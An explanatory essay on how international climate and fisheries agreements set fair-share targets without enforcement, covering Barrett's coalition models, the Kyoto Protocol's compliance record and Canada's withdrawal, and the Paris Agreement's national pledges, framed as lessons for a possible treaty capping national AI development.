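# Fair-share targets without enforcement: climate and fisheries agreements and their lessons for AI governance

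## Fair shares, consent and free riding

A fair-share target is the part of a common burden or limited resource that an international agreement assigns to one country. In a climate agreement, it is usually a ceiling on the country's greenhouse gas emissions or a percentage by which the country promises to cut them. In a fisheries agreement, it is a tonnage of fish. Governments have agreed on such targets many times, sometimes after years of argument, but some have then missed their targets, set themselves more generous ones or left the agreement. A treaty that capped each country's AI development would face the same problem, and climate and fisheries agreements provide several decades of evidence about it.

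Within a state, a parliament decides what each household owes in tax, and an agency backed by courts and police collects the money. No international body taxes or polices states. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but it holds that power for dealing with threats to peace, not missed quotas.

### Why treaties bind only the willing

A treaty creates legal duties only for states that have consented to it, normally by ratifying it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for other treaties, makes every treaty in force "binding upon the parties to it" (quoted in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*) and requires the parties to perform it in good faith.

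Parties can also leave. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw from a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Most environmental treaties contain an exit clause with a notice period. If a treaty has none, a state has a right to leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must then give twelve months' notice. Canada was one of 37 countries with emission cuts under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. It found the cuts costly and withdrew in 2011, as Harstad (2024) recounts in *On International Cooperation*. In 2013 it also left the International Tropical Timber Organization and the UN Convention to Combat Desertification. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* cites these two departures as evidence that governments often find it easier to quit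 an environmental agreement than to enter one.

When a state stays in an agreement but breaks its word, the other parties can complain, but Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, points out that the International Court of Justice can open a case only if the accused state consents. States sometimes consent in advance, but many have not. Economists who study treaties therefore assume that nobody outside will enforce them, and look for self-enforcing agreements, which each member prefers to keep given how the others would respond if it left or cheated.

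### A stable climate and a stock of fish

Climate and fisheries agreements cover different kinds of goods, and the difference matters for cheating. A stable climate is a public good, which means that nobody can exclude a country from it and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. A fish stock is a common-pool resource. It is also hard to keep others out, but the fish that one fleet catches are no longer available to other fleets.

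Free riding means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing one's own, and it works differently in climate and fisheries agreements. A country that free rides on climate policy avoids the cost of cutting emissions, but other countries' cuts still do some good. A country that overfishes takes the fish that its more careful neighbours left in the water, so their restraint can achieve nothing or even increase the overfishing country's catch. The difference is less sharp once negotiators cap total emissions, because permission to emit then becomes a limited pool too.

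Fur seals in the North Pacific are an early case of a common pool that states brought under control. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, describes how Canadian and Japanese crews hunted the seals wastefully at sea until they were nearly extinct. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (for Canada) banned hunting at sea. Russia and the United States, where the seals bred, then did all the harvesting and gave the other two a share of the pelts, which the 1957 version of the treaty set at 15 per cent each for Canada and Japan. Officials of any party could board and seize a suspect ship. If the parties could not agree on a remedy after a violation, any one of them could give notice to end the treaty nine months later, which would have returned all four to the open hunt. That threat was believable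 with four countries, and most of the theory below concerns whether anything like it can work among two hundred.

### Four ways to divide a total

Suppose a richer country with 50 million people emits 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a poorer one with 150 million people emits 300 million. They agree to limit their combined emissions to 600 million tonnes a year. The richer country earns 75 per cent of their combined income and produced 80 per cent of their combined past emissions. The numbers are invented, but countries do appeal to the principles they illustrate.

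| Principle | Richer country may emit | Poorer country may emit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 150 | 450 |
| Past responsibility (cuts in proportion to past emissions) | 340 | 260 |
| Ability to pay (cuts in proportion to income) | 350 | 250 |
| Existing use (same percentage cut for both) | 375 | 225 |

The richer country's allowance varies by 225 million tonnes depending on the principle, which is more than the total cut of 200 million tonnes the two countries have agreed on. Understandably, each side favours a different principle. Defenders of equal shares per person hold that nobody has a better claim to the atmosphere than anybody else; critics answer that a cold or thinly settled country needs more energy for the same standard of living. Past responsibility rests on the idea that whoever caused the problem should fix it, but people dispute what earlier generations could have known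 and which year to count from. Ability to pay places the burden on those who can most easily bear it, whoever caused the problem. Existing use disrupts the fewest livelihoods but rewards whoever took the most before the rules began. In fisheries, existing use means catch records, so countries with old fleets favour it and newcomers do not.

Treaties have often based cuts on existing use, perhaps because one percentage for everyone is easy to negotiate. Finus lists several, including the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, which set each party a 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions from 1980 levels. He objects that such treaties cost more than necessary, because the cheapest way to reach a given total is for countries with low costs per tonne to cut most. For greenhouse gases, he put developing and formerly communist countries in that group. Having these countries cut most looks like the reverse of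 sharing the burden by ability to pay. The two are compatible only if some countries can pay for cuts made in others, through transfers or trade in emission permits.

No authority exists to impose any principle of fair shares. A country that dislikes its share can decline to sign, so the shares negotiators set out as fair must also be acceptable to reluctant countries.

### Participation, compliance and depth

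An agreement can fail because too few countries join and stay in it (participation), because members do not do what it requires (compliance), or because it requires little beyond what they would have done anyway (depth). A treaty that required each country to do only what it had already planned would have full participation and compliance but change nothing.

Scholars of international law and politics disagreed about this last possibility. Abram and Antonia Chayes saw that treaties seldom impose sanctions, and argued that states comply because of a norm of keeping one's word. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states keep their promises because they avoid making demanding ones. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) objected that the Chayeses had considered compliance separately from participation, and that Downs and his colleagues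 had conflated the two. A norm may well oblige countries to keep the treaties they have joined, but no norm obliges them to join. Barrett argued that participation is the harder problem, because a country that cheats can do no more harm to the other members than it would by leaving. A punishment harsh enough to stop a country from leaving is therefore also harsh enough to stop it from cheating.

Harstad, unlike Barrett, considers cheating a bigger problem than staying out. If a country stays out, the members know from the start and do less. If it joins and cheats, it benefits from the others' full effort until they notice. A country also makes the decision to join only once, but it has to decide every day whether to comply. The disagreement depends largely on how quickly the other members can detect a breach and respond. Verification (checking by others that a party is doing what it agreed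 to do) therefore matters more on Harstad's view than on Barrett's.

Strengthening a treaty's depth, participation or compliance can weaken one of the others. Deeper cuts cost more, so fewer countries sign. Harsher penalties deter governments that are unsure they can meet their commitments. Bringing in reluctant countries may mean letting them set the terms. The membership counts that Finus gave in 2004 fit this pattern. The UN climate convention, which set no binding national ceilings on emissions, had 186 parties, while 38 countries originally accepted ceilings under Kyoto. The convention on long-range air pollution in Europe and North America had 48 parties, while its sulphur protocol had 22. These raw counts are weak evidence that depth alone kept countries away, partly because Kyoto's negotiators never asked developing countries to accept a ceiling.

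### Ten countries and a treaty

Barrett's 1998 paper contains a simple model in which each country either cuts its pollution or does not. If *z* countries cut, a country that does not cut receives *bz*, and one that does receives *dz* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of cutting. With ten identical countries, *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 2.5, cutting costs a country 2.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1.

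A country deciding alone will not cut, since it would give up 2.5 to get 1 back. Each country ends up with 0 if all ten decide that way, but with 7.5 if all ten cut, because each then receives 10 and gives up 2.5.

Suppose next that countries can choose whether to join a treaty. Members decide together whether to cut, based on their joint interest, while each outsider acts in its own interest. Members are also assumed always to comply, so the only temptation is to stay out.

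1. Two members would each receive 2 and pay 2.5, a loss of 0.5, so a treaty of two produces no cuts.
2. Three members each receive 3 and pay 2.5. They cut, and each gains 0.5. The seven outsiders receive 3 apiece and pay nothing.
3. If one of the three leaves, the remaining two are back in the first case and stop cutting. The leaver falls from 0.5 to 0, so it stays.
4. If a fourth country joins, it receives 4 and pays 2.5, a gain of 1.5. Outside it had 3, so it does not join. In a treaty that somehow had four members, any one of them would do better to walk out, because the other three would carry on.

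The fourth step applies to every larger treaty. As long as the others keep cutting, a member that leaves saves 2.5 and loses 1, a net gain of 1.5.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 9 | 75 |

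A treaty that produces cuts is therefore stable only with three members. Economists call it internally stable because no member wants to leave, and externally stable because no outsider wants to join. The ten countries together get 22.5 out of a possible 75. The three that make the cuts are also the worst off, and the model does not determine which countries they will be or what they owe the world once the other seven have declined to join.

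The treaty of three is stable because if any member left, the other two would no longer find it worth cutting. Burger and Kolstad (2009), in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, prove the general rule for this kind of game. The stable number of members is the cost of cutting divided by the benefit of one cut, rounded up to a whole number, so 2.5 here gives three members. Unfortunately, this means that all countries join when there is little to gain from it. If the cost rises to 9.5, all ten join, since nine would not find it worth continuing without the tenth, but each gains only 0.5 and the world gains 5.

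### What Barrett concluded, and how far it holds

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had used two other models to reach the same view, that when many countries share a resource, agreements can do little to improve on what those countries would do separately. One model determines membership, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of outsiders together, and the other is a repeated game between countries.

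Much of the later literature lets countries choose how much to cut, with each further tonne costing more than the last. In Harstad's version, each of the *m* members cuts in proportion to *m* − 1, the number of partners who benefit. Up to a common factor, a member's payoff is then (*m* − 1)²/2, and it would get (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2) by leaving and enjoying the smaller cuts of the rest. Staying is at least as good only if *m* is 3 or less. The sizes of the costs and benefits cancel out of this comparison, so cheaper cuts do not help in this version. The answer can change when countries differ. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) finds that a country gains from joining only if the other members' combined population is at most twice its own, so small countries have the strongest incentive to free ride. Small coalitions remain the standard finding. *Formation of international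 environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) still summarises the founding papers as predicting two or three members unless something adds to the incentive to join.

People behaved rather differently in a laboratory experiment by Burger and Kolstad, in which 80 students played a game of this kind for money in groups of ten. When the public project was worth relatively little to each player, theory predicted coalitions of four, and the average was 3.5. When it was worth twice as much, theory predicted that coalitions would shrink to two, but they grew to an average of 5.1. The students seem to have joined because there was more to gain. Governments may not act like students with twenty dollars at stake, but the result is a reason not to treat the inverse link between gains and membership as a law.

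### When countries meet again

Real governments deal with each other year after year, so a country that cheats now can suffer for it later. Suppose all ten countries cut each year and threaten to stop for good if anyone cheats. A country that cheats gets 9 in the first year and 0 in every later year, while one that stays honest gets 7.5 every year. Staying honest is therefore better for any country that values next year's payoff at least one sixth as much as this year's, which requires little patience. In Harstad's version of the game, which has rising costs, countries must value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. By this reasoning, cooperation could include all ten countries, or even two hundred.

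The weak point is the threat that, once a country has cheated, the other nine will stop cutting and accept 0. They would get 6.5 each if they carried on without the cheat, and 7.5 each if they forgave it and started afresh. They therefore have good reason to agree not to carry out the punishment, and a country that foresees this will not fear it. Barrett counts a threat as credible only if the countries that must carry it out would not jointly prefer to call it off. The threat fails this test with ten countries but passes with three, because when one of the three cheats, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing to cut. For the costs and benefits in the example, his condition allows full cooperation only among three countries or fewer, the same limit as when the game is played once.

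Repetition does more to sustain cooperation in other settings. A companion chapter from FAO describes a case with different costs and benefits in which up to 67 countries could sustain full cooperation, or 102 if each unit of cutting cost them less. The gain from cooperating, on the chapter's scaled measure, falls from 0.49 to 0.21 as the number of countries rises. But where each country's cost falls as more countries take part, Barrett found cooperation slightly easier to sustain in a one-time game than in a repeated one.

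Foresight can also help a treaty hold. The reasoning above assumes that a country that leaves expects all the others to stay. If it expects others to follow, a treaty of six can hold in the ten-country game, because a country thinking of leaving would foresee the group shrinking to three, which would give it 3 instead of the 3.5 it gets as a member. For the version with rising costs, Harstad reports stable sizes of 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20.

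An agreement might also attract more members by asking less of each. Harstad describes one in which members give their partners' benefits a weight *w* below 1 when they set their cuts. The largest stable membership is then 1 + 2/*w*, which is three countries at full weight, five at a half and 21 at a tenth. At the larger sizes each member cuts as much as it would in the three-country agreement, because it has more partners to consider, and the total cut is larger. The advantage disappears when there are no more countries to attract, or when many of the members would have joined a deeper agreement anyway. However, *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) found in laboratory experiments that coalitions that asked for less did not attract more members. Groups did do better when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal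 bound them all, which suggests that how countries agree on the terms may matter as much as how light the terms are.

Actual treaties often have far more than three members, a mismatch economists call the paradox of international agreements. This may be partly because many treaties are shallow. Finus reports that the few studies available in 2004 found cuts close to what countries would have made in their own interest. But a treaty can also change the payoffs, for example by restricting trade with outsiders, so that a country is better off as a member once enough others have joined. Barrett noted in 1998 that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had such a deterrent against free riders, and that the Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, had none.

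## The Kyoto Protocol: binding targets with a weak penalty

The Kyoto Protocol was the first treaty to limit the greenhouse gas emissions of individual countries. Governments adopted it in December 1997 as an addition to the 1992 UN climate convention, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005. It set an emission limit for each of 38 industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. Together, the limits were about 5 per cent below these countries' 1990 emissions.

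Each country with a limit received one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in five other gases, that it could emit over the five years. After the period ended, the country had to hand in an allowance for each tonne it had emitted. If it ran short, it could buy spare allowances from another country or earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions abroad. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) issued such credits for projects in developing countries. Countries could save leftover allowances for the next period but could not borrow allowances from it.

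### How countries bargained over the limits

National targets had a poor record before Kyoto. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to make that cut at home, and none of them did (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). In Berlin in 1995, the industrialised countries agreed to negotiate emission limits with deadlines. This agreement, the "Berlin Mandate", exempted developing countries from the limits.

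The exemption followed from the climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". *Compliance mechanisms in Kyoto* (Manguiat, 2020) describes the protocol as putting this principle into practice. Past responsibility and ability to pay therefore decided which countries had a limit. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, thought the exemption was also practical, because most poor countries would have rejected a treaty that cost them money.

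Existing use mattered more in setting the size of each limit, since every limit was a percentage of the country's own past emissions. The percentages themselves came out of bargaining. The European Union arrived in Kyoto offering to cut three gases by 15 per cent if other rich countries did the same. They refused, the United States insisted on covering six gases, and the EU settled for 8 per cent. Barrett's 2008 paper compares the limits with emissions in 2005, leaving out forests and land use:

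| Country | Limit, relative to base year | Emissions in 2005, relative to base year | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% | 31.3 over |
| United States | −7% | +16.3% | 23.3 over |
| Australia | +8% | +25.6% | 17.6 over |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% | 12.9 over |
| EU (15 members) | −8% | −1.5% | 6.5 over |
| Poland | −6% | −32.0% | 26.0 under |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% | 28.7 under |
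| Ukraine | 0% | −54.7% | 54.7 under |

The base year was normally 1990, but Poland and three other formerly communist countries chose earlier years, before their economies collapsed. Russia and Ukraine kept 1990 and still had far more allowances than they needed. Critics called the spare allowances "hot air", because a buyer could use them to emit more while the seller did nothing to emit less.

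Barrett illustrated the effect in 1998 with projections for the year 2000. Russia's limit was 2,389 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but it was on course to emit only 1,983 million. The United States had a limit of 4,610 million. If Russia sold it the unused 406 million tonnes, the two countries could together emit 6,999 million tonnes, compared with 6,593 million without the trade. Barrett thought the formerly communist countries had received more than it took to get them to join. But he conceded that with less hot air for sale, the other industrialised countries would probably have demanded looser limits.

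### The United States stays out

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a non-binding resolution against any climate treaty that limited only industrialised countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The United States can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the Senate agree. President Clinton said he would not submit the protocol without "meaningful participation" by key developing countries, and he never submitted it. In March 2001, George W. Bush's administration rejected it.

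The US refusal to ratify gave other countries a great deal of bargaining power. The protocol could enter into force only once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 per cent, so the treaty would fail if countries with more than another 9 per cent stayed out. Russia, with 17.5 per cent, could have blocked it alone, and Japan and Canada, with nearly 12 per cent combined, could have blocked it together.

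Both worried that industry would move to countries without limits. Barrett reports that they would ratify only if they received generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests, the details of which the 1997 text had left open. *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) describes other concessions. A land-use rule increased Australia's allowances by 31.6 per cent of its base-year emissions, and another rule let Iceland exclude 14 per cent of its emissions. These concessions helped keep countries in the treaty but reduced what it required of them.

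### The Compliance Committee and the 1.3 rule

The negotiators at Kyoto left the penalties for later. They drew up a compliance system at Marrakesh in 2001, and the protocol's parties adopted it in Montreal in December 2005. Each country with a limit reported its emissions and allowance holdings every year. Expert teams reviewed the reports and referred unresolved problems to a Compliance Committee with two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch gave advice and assistance, and was supposed to act as what Climate Action Network (2021), a campaign coalition, calls an "early warning system" for countries likely to miss their limits. The enforcement branch ruled on whether countries had met their limits, followed the reporting rules and qualified to trade. After the experts finished reviewing the final year's emissions, countries had 100 days to buy any allowances they still lacked.

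When the protocol's compliance committee started work in 2006, the head of the UN Environment Programme, Klaus Toepfer, said it gave the protocol "teeth", according to IEMA's *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases* (2006). According to the UNFCCC, the climate convention's secretariat, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period plus a further 30 per cent, submit a plan for getting back into compliance, and stop selling allowances.

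Suppose a country has a limit of 500 million tonnes for the first period, emits 560 million and buys no allowances to cover the extra 60 million. The enforcement branch deducts 60 × 1.3 = 78 million tonnes from its allowances for the next period, so a limit of 480 million would fall to 402 million. The country has in effect borrowed 60 million tonnes at 30 per cent interest, which is not especially harsh, since it amounts to a little over 5 per cent a year if the country repays after five years.

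The country also has several ways to avoid repaying:

- It can bargain for a looser limit. It negotiates its next limit knowing what it owes, and if the others let it have 558 million instead of 480 million, the deduction brings it back to 480 million and the penalty has cost it nothing. The others may see what it is doing, but they want its signature.
- It can miss the next limit too. If it emits 480 million against the reduced limit of 402 million, it is again 78 million over, and its debt grows to about 101 million. The penalty for not repaying is a larger debt.
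- It can refuse a new limit, or leave. Japan and Russia remained parties to the protocol but took no target for 2013 to 2020. A country without a limit has no allowances from which anyone can deduct.

The ban on selling allowances is a stronger threat to countries with some to spare, but those countries have rarely exceeded their limits.

*Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) models a stricter version of this system, in which treaty members pay an independent body to audit them at random and fine those that cheat. A member complies if the fine, multiplied by the chance of an audit, is at least what it would save by cheating. In the ten-country example of the previous section, a member that cheated unnoticed would save 1.5, so if the body audits one member in four, the fine must be at least 6. Paying for the audits also makes membership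 more expensive, so a treaty is worth having in fewer cases but needs more members when it does form. If each member pays 1 for the audits, the smallest worthwhile treaty in the example grows from three countries to four. Kyoto's annual reviews were likely to detect cheating, but its penalty was weak because a country could largely choose whether to accept it.

### Were the consequences legally binding?

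Under Article 18 of the protocol, the parties had to approve procedures for dealing with non-compliance, but any with "binding consequences" required an amendment to the protocol, as the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, explains. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so a government that feared the penalty could have declined to ratify the amendment.

The UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) shows that the Montreal meeting had both options on its agenda: a draft decision to adopt the compliance procedures and a Saudi proposal to amend the protocol. The parties chose a decision, which applied to all of them at once and needed no ratification. Another UNFCCC (2005) text from the same session reserved the parties' right to decide the legal form of the procedures.

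On a literal reading of Article 18, the consequences were not binding. A country that exceeded its limit would have broken the treaty, but refusing the 30 per cent surcharge would not have been a further breach. The opposing argument is that the parties had jointly adopted the procedures and set up a committee to apply them, so a country could hardly treat the committee's rulings as mere advice.

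The dispute made little practical difference to the trading ban. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* criticises the enforcement branch for having no power of sanction or coercion, but notes that it could deny a country access to the registry through which allowances moved. The deduction was easier to avoid because it depended on the country having a limit in the next period. No country could receive a limit without its consent, so a country could escape the deduction by refusing one, even if the penalty were fully binding.

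### Canada leaves

Canada ratified the protocol but did not adopt policies that would have met its limit. The government that ratified it predicted in 2005 that emissions would be 45 per cent over the limit by 2010. Its successor gave up on the target and projected an excess of about 34 per cent, according to Barrett. Both forecasts came before the 2008–2009 recession, so the final excess may well have been smaller. Morel and Shishlov confirm from data for 2008 to 2012 that Canada exceeded its limit.

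If Canada had exceeded its allowance by 34 per cent, as forecast, the 1.3 rule would have cut a second allowance of the same size by 44 per cent. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and ceased to be a party in December 2012. The deadline for handing in allowances came almost three years later, in November 2015, so the enforcement branch never had an excess to rule on. In 1998, Barrett had warned of such a withdrawal.

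### The record for 2008 to 2012

The 36 countries that took part to the end all met their limits once the units they had bought and sold were counted. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) uses the final data on emissions and allowance transfers, which became available at the end of 2015. Before trading, 27 of the countries were within their limits. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) had a combined excess of only about 1 per cent of the emissions that Kyoto capped, which they covered through the treaty's flexible mechanisms.

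The 36 countries together emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. Hot air accounted for 2.2 billion tonnes of that and the forestry rules for 0.4 billion. Without the hot air, the group would still have complied, with 0.2 billion tonnes to spare. If the forestry rules had been removed too, it would have exceeded its limits by 0.2 billion tonnes. The CDM's credits of 0.3 billion tonnes a year could just have covered that excess.

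Morel and Shishlov calculate that the members' combined target of a 4 per cent cut would have been 22.5 per cent if it had accounted for the reductions the formerly communist countries had already made by 1997. The members met even that stricter target, cutting emissions by 24 per cent. But if the United States and Canada were included, with the same adjustment for earlier reductions, the group would have missed its target by about 1.2 billion tonnes a year.

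The recession also helped. Annual emissions in developed countries fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009, although some of that fall was in North America and did not improve the members' record. Morel and Shishlov cite longer-term causes, including a switch from oil to gas, the growth of services and cleaner industry. In member countries outside the former communist bloc, however, emissions from the goods people consumed, including imports, rose by 5.9 per cent between 1990 and 2011. Neither study estimates how much of the fall in emissions the protocol caused.

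With no excess emissions to punish, the enforcement branch dealt with accounting problems. It suspended Ukraine from trading in 2011 over faulty emissions reports and, according to Climate Case Chart, lifted the suspension in March 2012. Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol* (2015) reported that Ukraine missed the November 2015 deadline for handing in allowances, although it held about 4 billion and needed only 2 billion. In the UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2016), the branch found Ukraine in breach of the reporting rules but said it could not determine whether Ukraine had exceeded its emission limit. It closed the case a year later, after Ukraine had handed in the allowances. These cases suggest that the system could get a cooperative government to fix its accounts, but it never had to make an unwilling one cut emissions.

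Members had more than 13 billion allowances left over, which also complicated the next round of targets. Poland, Russia and Ukraine resisted cancelling this surplus at the 2012 talks in Doha. Carbon Market Watch's *Bursting Kyoto's Hot Air Bubble* (2012) describes the resulting compromise, which let countries with a new target use their own surplus but limited what they could buy from others to 2 per cent of their own first-period allowances. Several of the most likely buyers, including the EU and Japan, promised not to buy any.

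### Barrett's criticism and the compliance record

Barrett argued in 2008 that Kyoto failed on participation, compliance and depth. He contrasted it with the World Trade Organization. The WTO ruled against tariffs that the United States had put on imported steel in 2002, and its rules let the EU retaliate. The EU drew up tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. The EU had its own reasons to carry out the threat, and the United States did not want to leave the WTO and lose the benefits of membership. Under Kyoto, a penalised country could leave and still benefit from the other countries' climate action.

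The members complied, so Barrett was too pessimistic, at least about the countries that stayed. His table showed Japan, Spain and several others well over their limits in 2005, but all of them eventually complied. He had also written, however, that countries could comply fairly easily by buying hot air (surplus emission allowances), and that global emissions might then be no lower than without the treaty.

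Both the criticism and the reply can be right, because a country can comply fully with a limit that doesn't require it to change anything. Russia and Ukraine complied without cutting anything for the treaty's sake. Canada and the United States, the two countries furthest over their limits in the table above, don't count against the compliance record because they were outside the treaty by the end. Countries that did need allowances could by then buy them cheaply. *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?*, an article in the campaigners' newsletter ECO, put the price at 13 euros a tonne in 2008 and less than 0.50 euros in 2012. At those prices, the imaginary country that was 60 million tonnes over its limit would have paid 780 million euros to comply in 2008 and under 30 million in 2012.

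Japan is probably the best evidence that the binding limits had some effect of their own. Its emissions were over its limit, and no EU institution could press it to comply. It could have risked the penalty under the 1.3 rule, but Morel and Shishlov found that it bought units steadily throughout the period. It then declined a target for the next period. By 2015 governments had given up negotiating each other's limits, and in the Paris Agreement they adopted pledges that each country sets for itself.

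## The Paris Agreement: national pledges under public review

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, and it entered into force in November 2016. Nearly every country joined, including the large developing countries that Kyoto had exempted. Each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The agreement adds a shared temperature goal and a timetable for reporting, reviewing and renewing the pledges. Its designers hoped that public scrutiny would push countries to promise more and keep their promises.

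### How the agreement works

The shared goal is to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Countries work towards it in a repeating cycle:

1. Every five years, each country submits a new NDC, which should go further than its last one and reflect its "highest possible ambition". The country chooses the kind of target. The EU promises a percentage cut in its total emissions, while India promises to emit less per unit of economic output.
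2. Every two years, the country reports its emissions and its progress towards the NDC, although the poorest countries and small islands may report less often. Experts review the report, and other governments can ask questions about it.
3. Every five years, the parties hold a global stocktake, which compares the world's combined progress with the temperature goal but gives no country a mark of its own. The first ended in Dubai in 2023. The next is due in 2028, although National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* notes doubts about whether the UN's climate science panel will have its next report ready in time.

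Article 15 created a committee of 12 experts to promote compliance and requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case on its own initiative if a country fails to submit an NDC or a compulsory report. It can then talk to the country's government, help the government find money or expertise, recommend a plan or publish a finding of fact. It cannot judge whether an NDC is ambitious enough or penalise a country for missing it.

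Even the filing deadlines have little force. *UNEP* (Tandon and Keating, 2025), an article on the website Carbon Brief, reports that 95 per cent of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for their latest NDCs. By September, only 64 countries had submitted or announced one.

### What countries must do and what they need not do

A party must prepare, submit and maintain an NDC and pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving it, but has no duty to succeed. Suppose a country pledges to cut its emissions by 40 per cent by 2035, introduces a carbon tax and subsidies for clean power, and cuts them by only 25 per cent. It has missed its target without necessarily breaking the agreement. A country that never submitted an NDC, or submitted one and then did nothing to achieve it, would be in breach.

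Negotiators drafted the agreement this way partly because of the US Senate, which had made clear before Kyoto that it would reject binding limits of that kind. In the last hours of the Paris conference, American officials noticed that, under the draft text, developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission targets. They objected, and the secretariat read out a change to "should" as a technical correction. President Obama could then join without seeking the Senate's consent.

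A later president could leave just as easily. The United States left under President Trump in November 2020 and rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later, leaving the United States outside the agreement with Iran, Libya and Yemen. In January 2026 Trump announced that the country would also leave the 1992 climate convention. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president may have to rejoin both.

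### Dividing the remaining carbon budget

The Paris Agreement sets a global goal but gives no body the job of working out each country's share of the effort. Outside researchers have done so, often starting from the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit before warming reaches a given level. *Global carbon budget* (CSIRO, 2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency of the latest annual estimate, puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The world is on course to emit 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026.

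Take a country with 4 per cent of the world's population and 13 per cent of its current emissions, which is roughly the position of the United States. It emits about 5.6 billion tonnes a year. The table gives its share of the budget in billions of tonnes, and how long that share would last at its current rate:

| Warming limit | Left for the world | Equal per person | Existing use |
|---|---|---|---|
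| 1.5°C | 150 | 6.0 (1.1 years) | 19.5 (3.5 years) |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 20.4 (3.6 years) | 66.3 (11.8 years) |
| 2°C | 1,035 | 41.4 (7.4 years) | 134.6 (23.9 years) |

A country's share would last twice as long if it cut its emissions to zero in a straight line instead of holding them constant. For 2°C, it would have about 15 years to reach zero if shares were equal per person and about 48 if they were based on existing use. Either timeline could look like a serious climate plan, but the second lets the country emit more than three times as much.

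If past emissions were counted, the country would have no emissions budget left. Past global emissions have used at least four fifths of the total budget for 1.5°C, according to a draft text from the 2026 UN climate summit described in Hindustan Times' *No deal*. If the country caused 13 per cent of those emissions, it has used about 10 per cent of the total budget, while its equal per-person share would have been 4 per cent.

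The size of the budget is uncertain too. The IGCC, a yearly update of climate indicators, put it at 130 billion tonnes at the start of 2026. For the country in the example, though, the choice of principle matters much more than the choice of estimate.

Climate Action Tracker, a project run by two research institutes, tries to rate NDCs without choosing a single principle. It collects published studies that apply different principles, which gives each country a range of possible fair shares from strict to lenient. It then finds where the country's target falls in that range and estimates how much the world would warm if every other country's target fell at the same point in its own range. A government therefore can't earn a good rating just by picking the principle that suits it best. It can still object that choosing which studies to include was itself a judgement about fairness.

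Governments tend to pick the principle that suits them. In the earlier example, two countries agreed to emit no more than 600 million tonnes a year together, but the shares they would each prefer add up to 825 million, more than the 800 million they emitted to begin with.

Yann Robiou du Pont and Malte Meinshausen made the same calculation for the whole world in *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges* (2018). They took a global emissions path that kept warming well below 2°C, divided it among countries in five ways, and gave each country the most lenient of its five results. The total for 2030 matched the emissions that countries had pledged. If countries kept choosing this way, warming would reach 2.3°C by 2100 in the median estimate.

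Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen also calculated how much stricter the goal would have to be to make up for this. If every country kept its favourite principle but applied it to a goal of 1.3°C, the world could stay well below 2°C, and a goal of 1.1°C could achieve 1.5°C. They also estimated how much warming would result if every country were as ambitious as one of the large emitters, judged by its pledge at the time: 2.6°C for India's pledge, 3.2°C for the EU's, 4°C for that of the United States and over 5.1°C for China's. Governments may have pledged what they found convenient and looked for a principle afterwards, so the match with the 2030 pledges does not prove that they reasoned from any principle of fairness. Total emissions would be too high either way.

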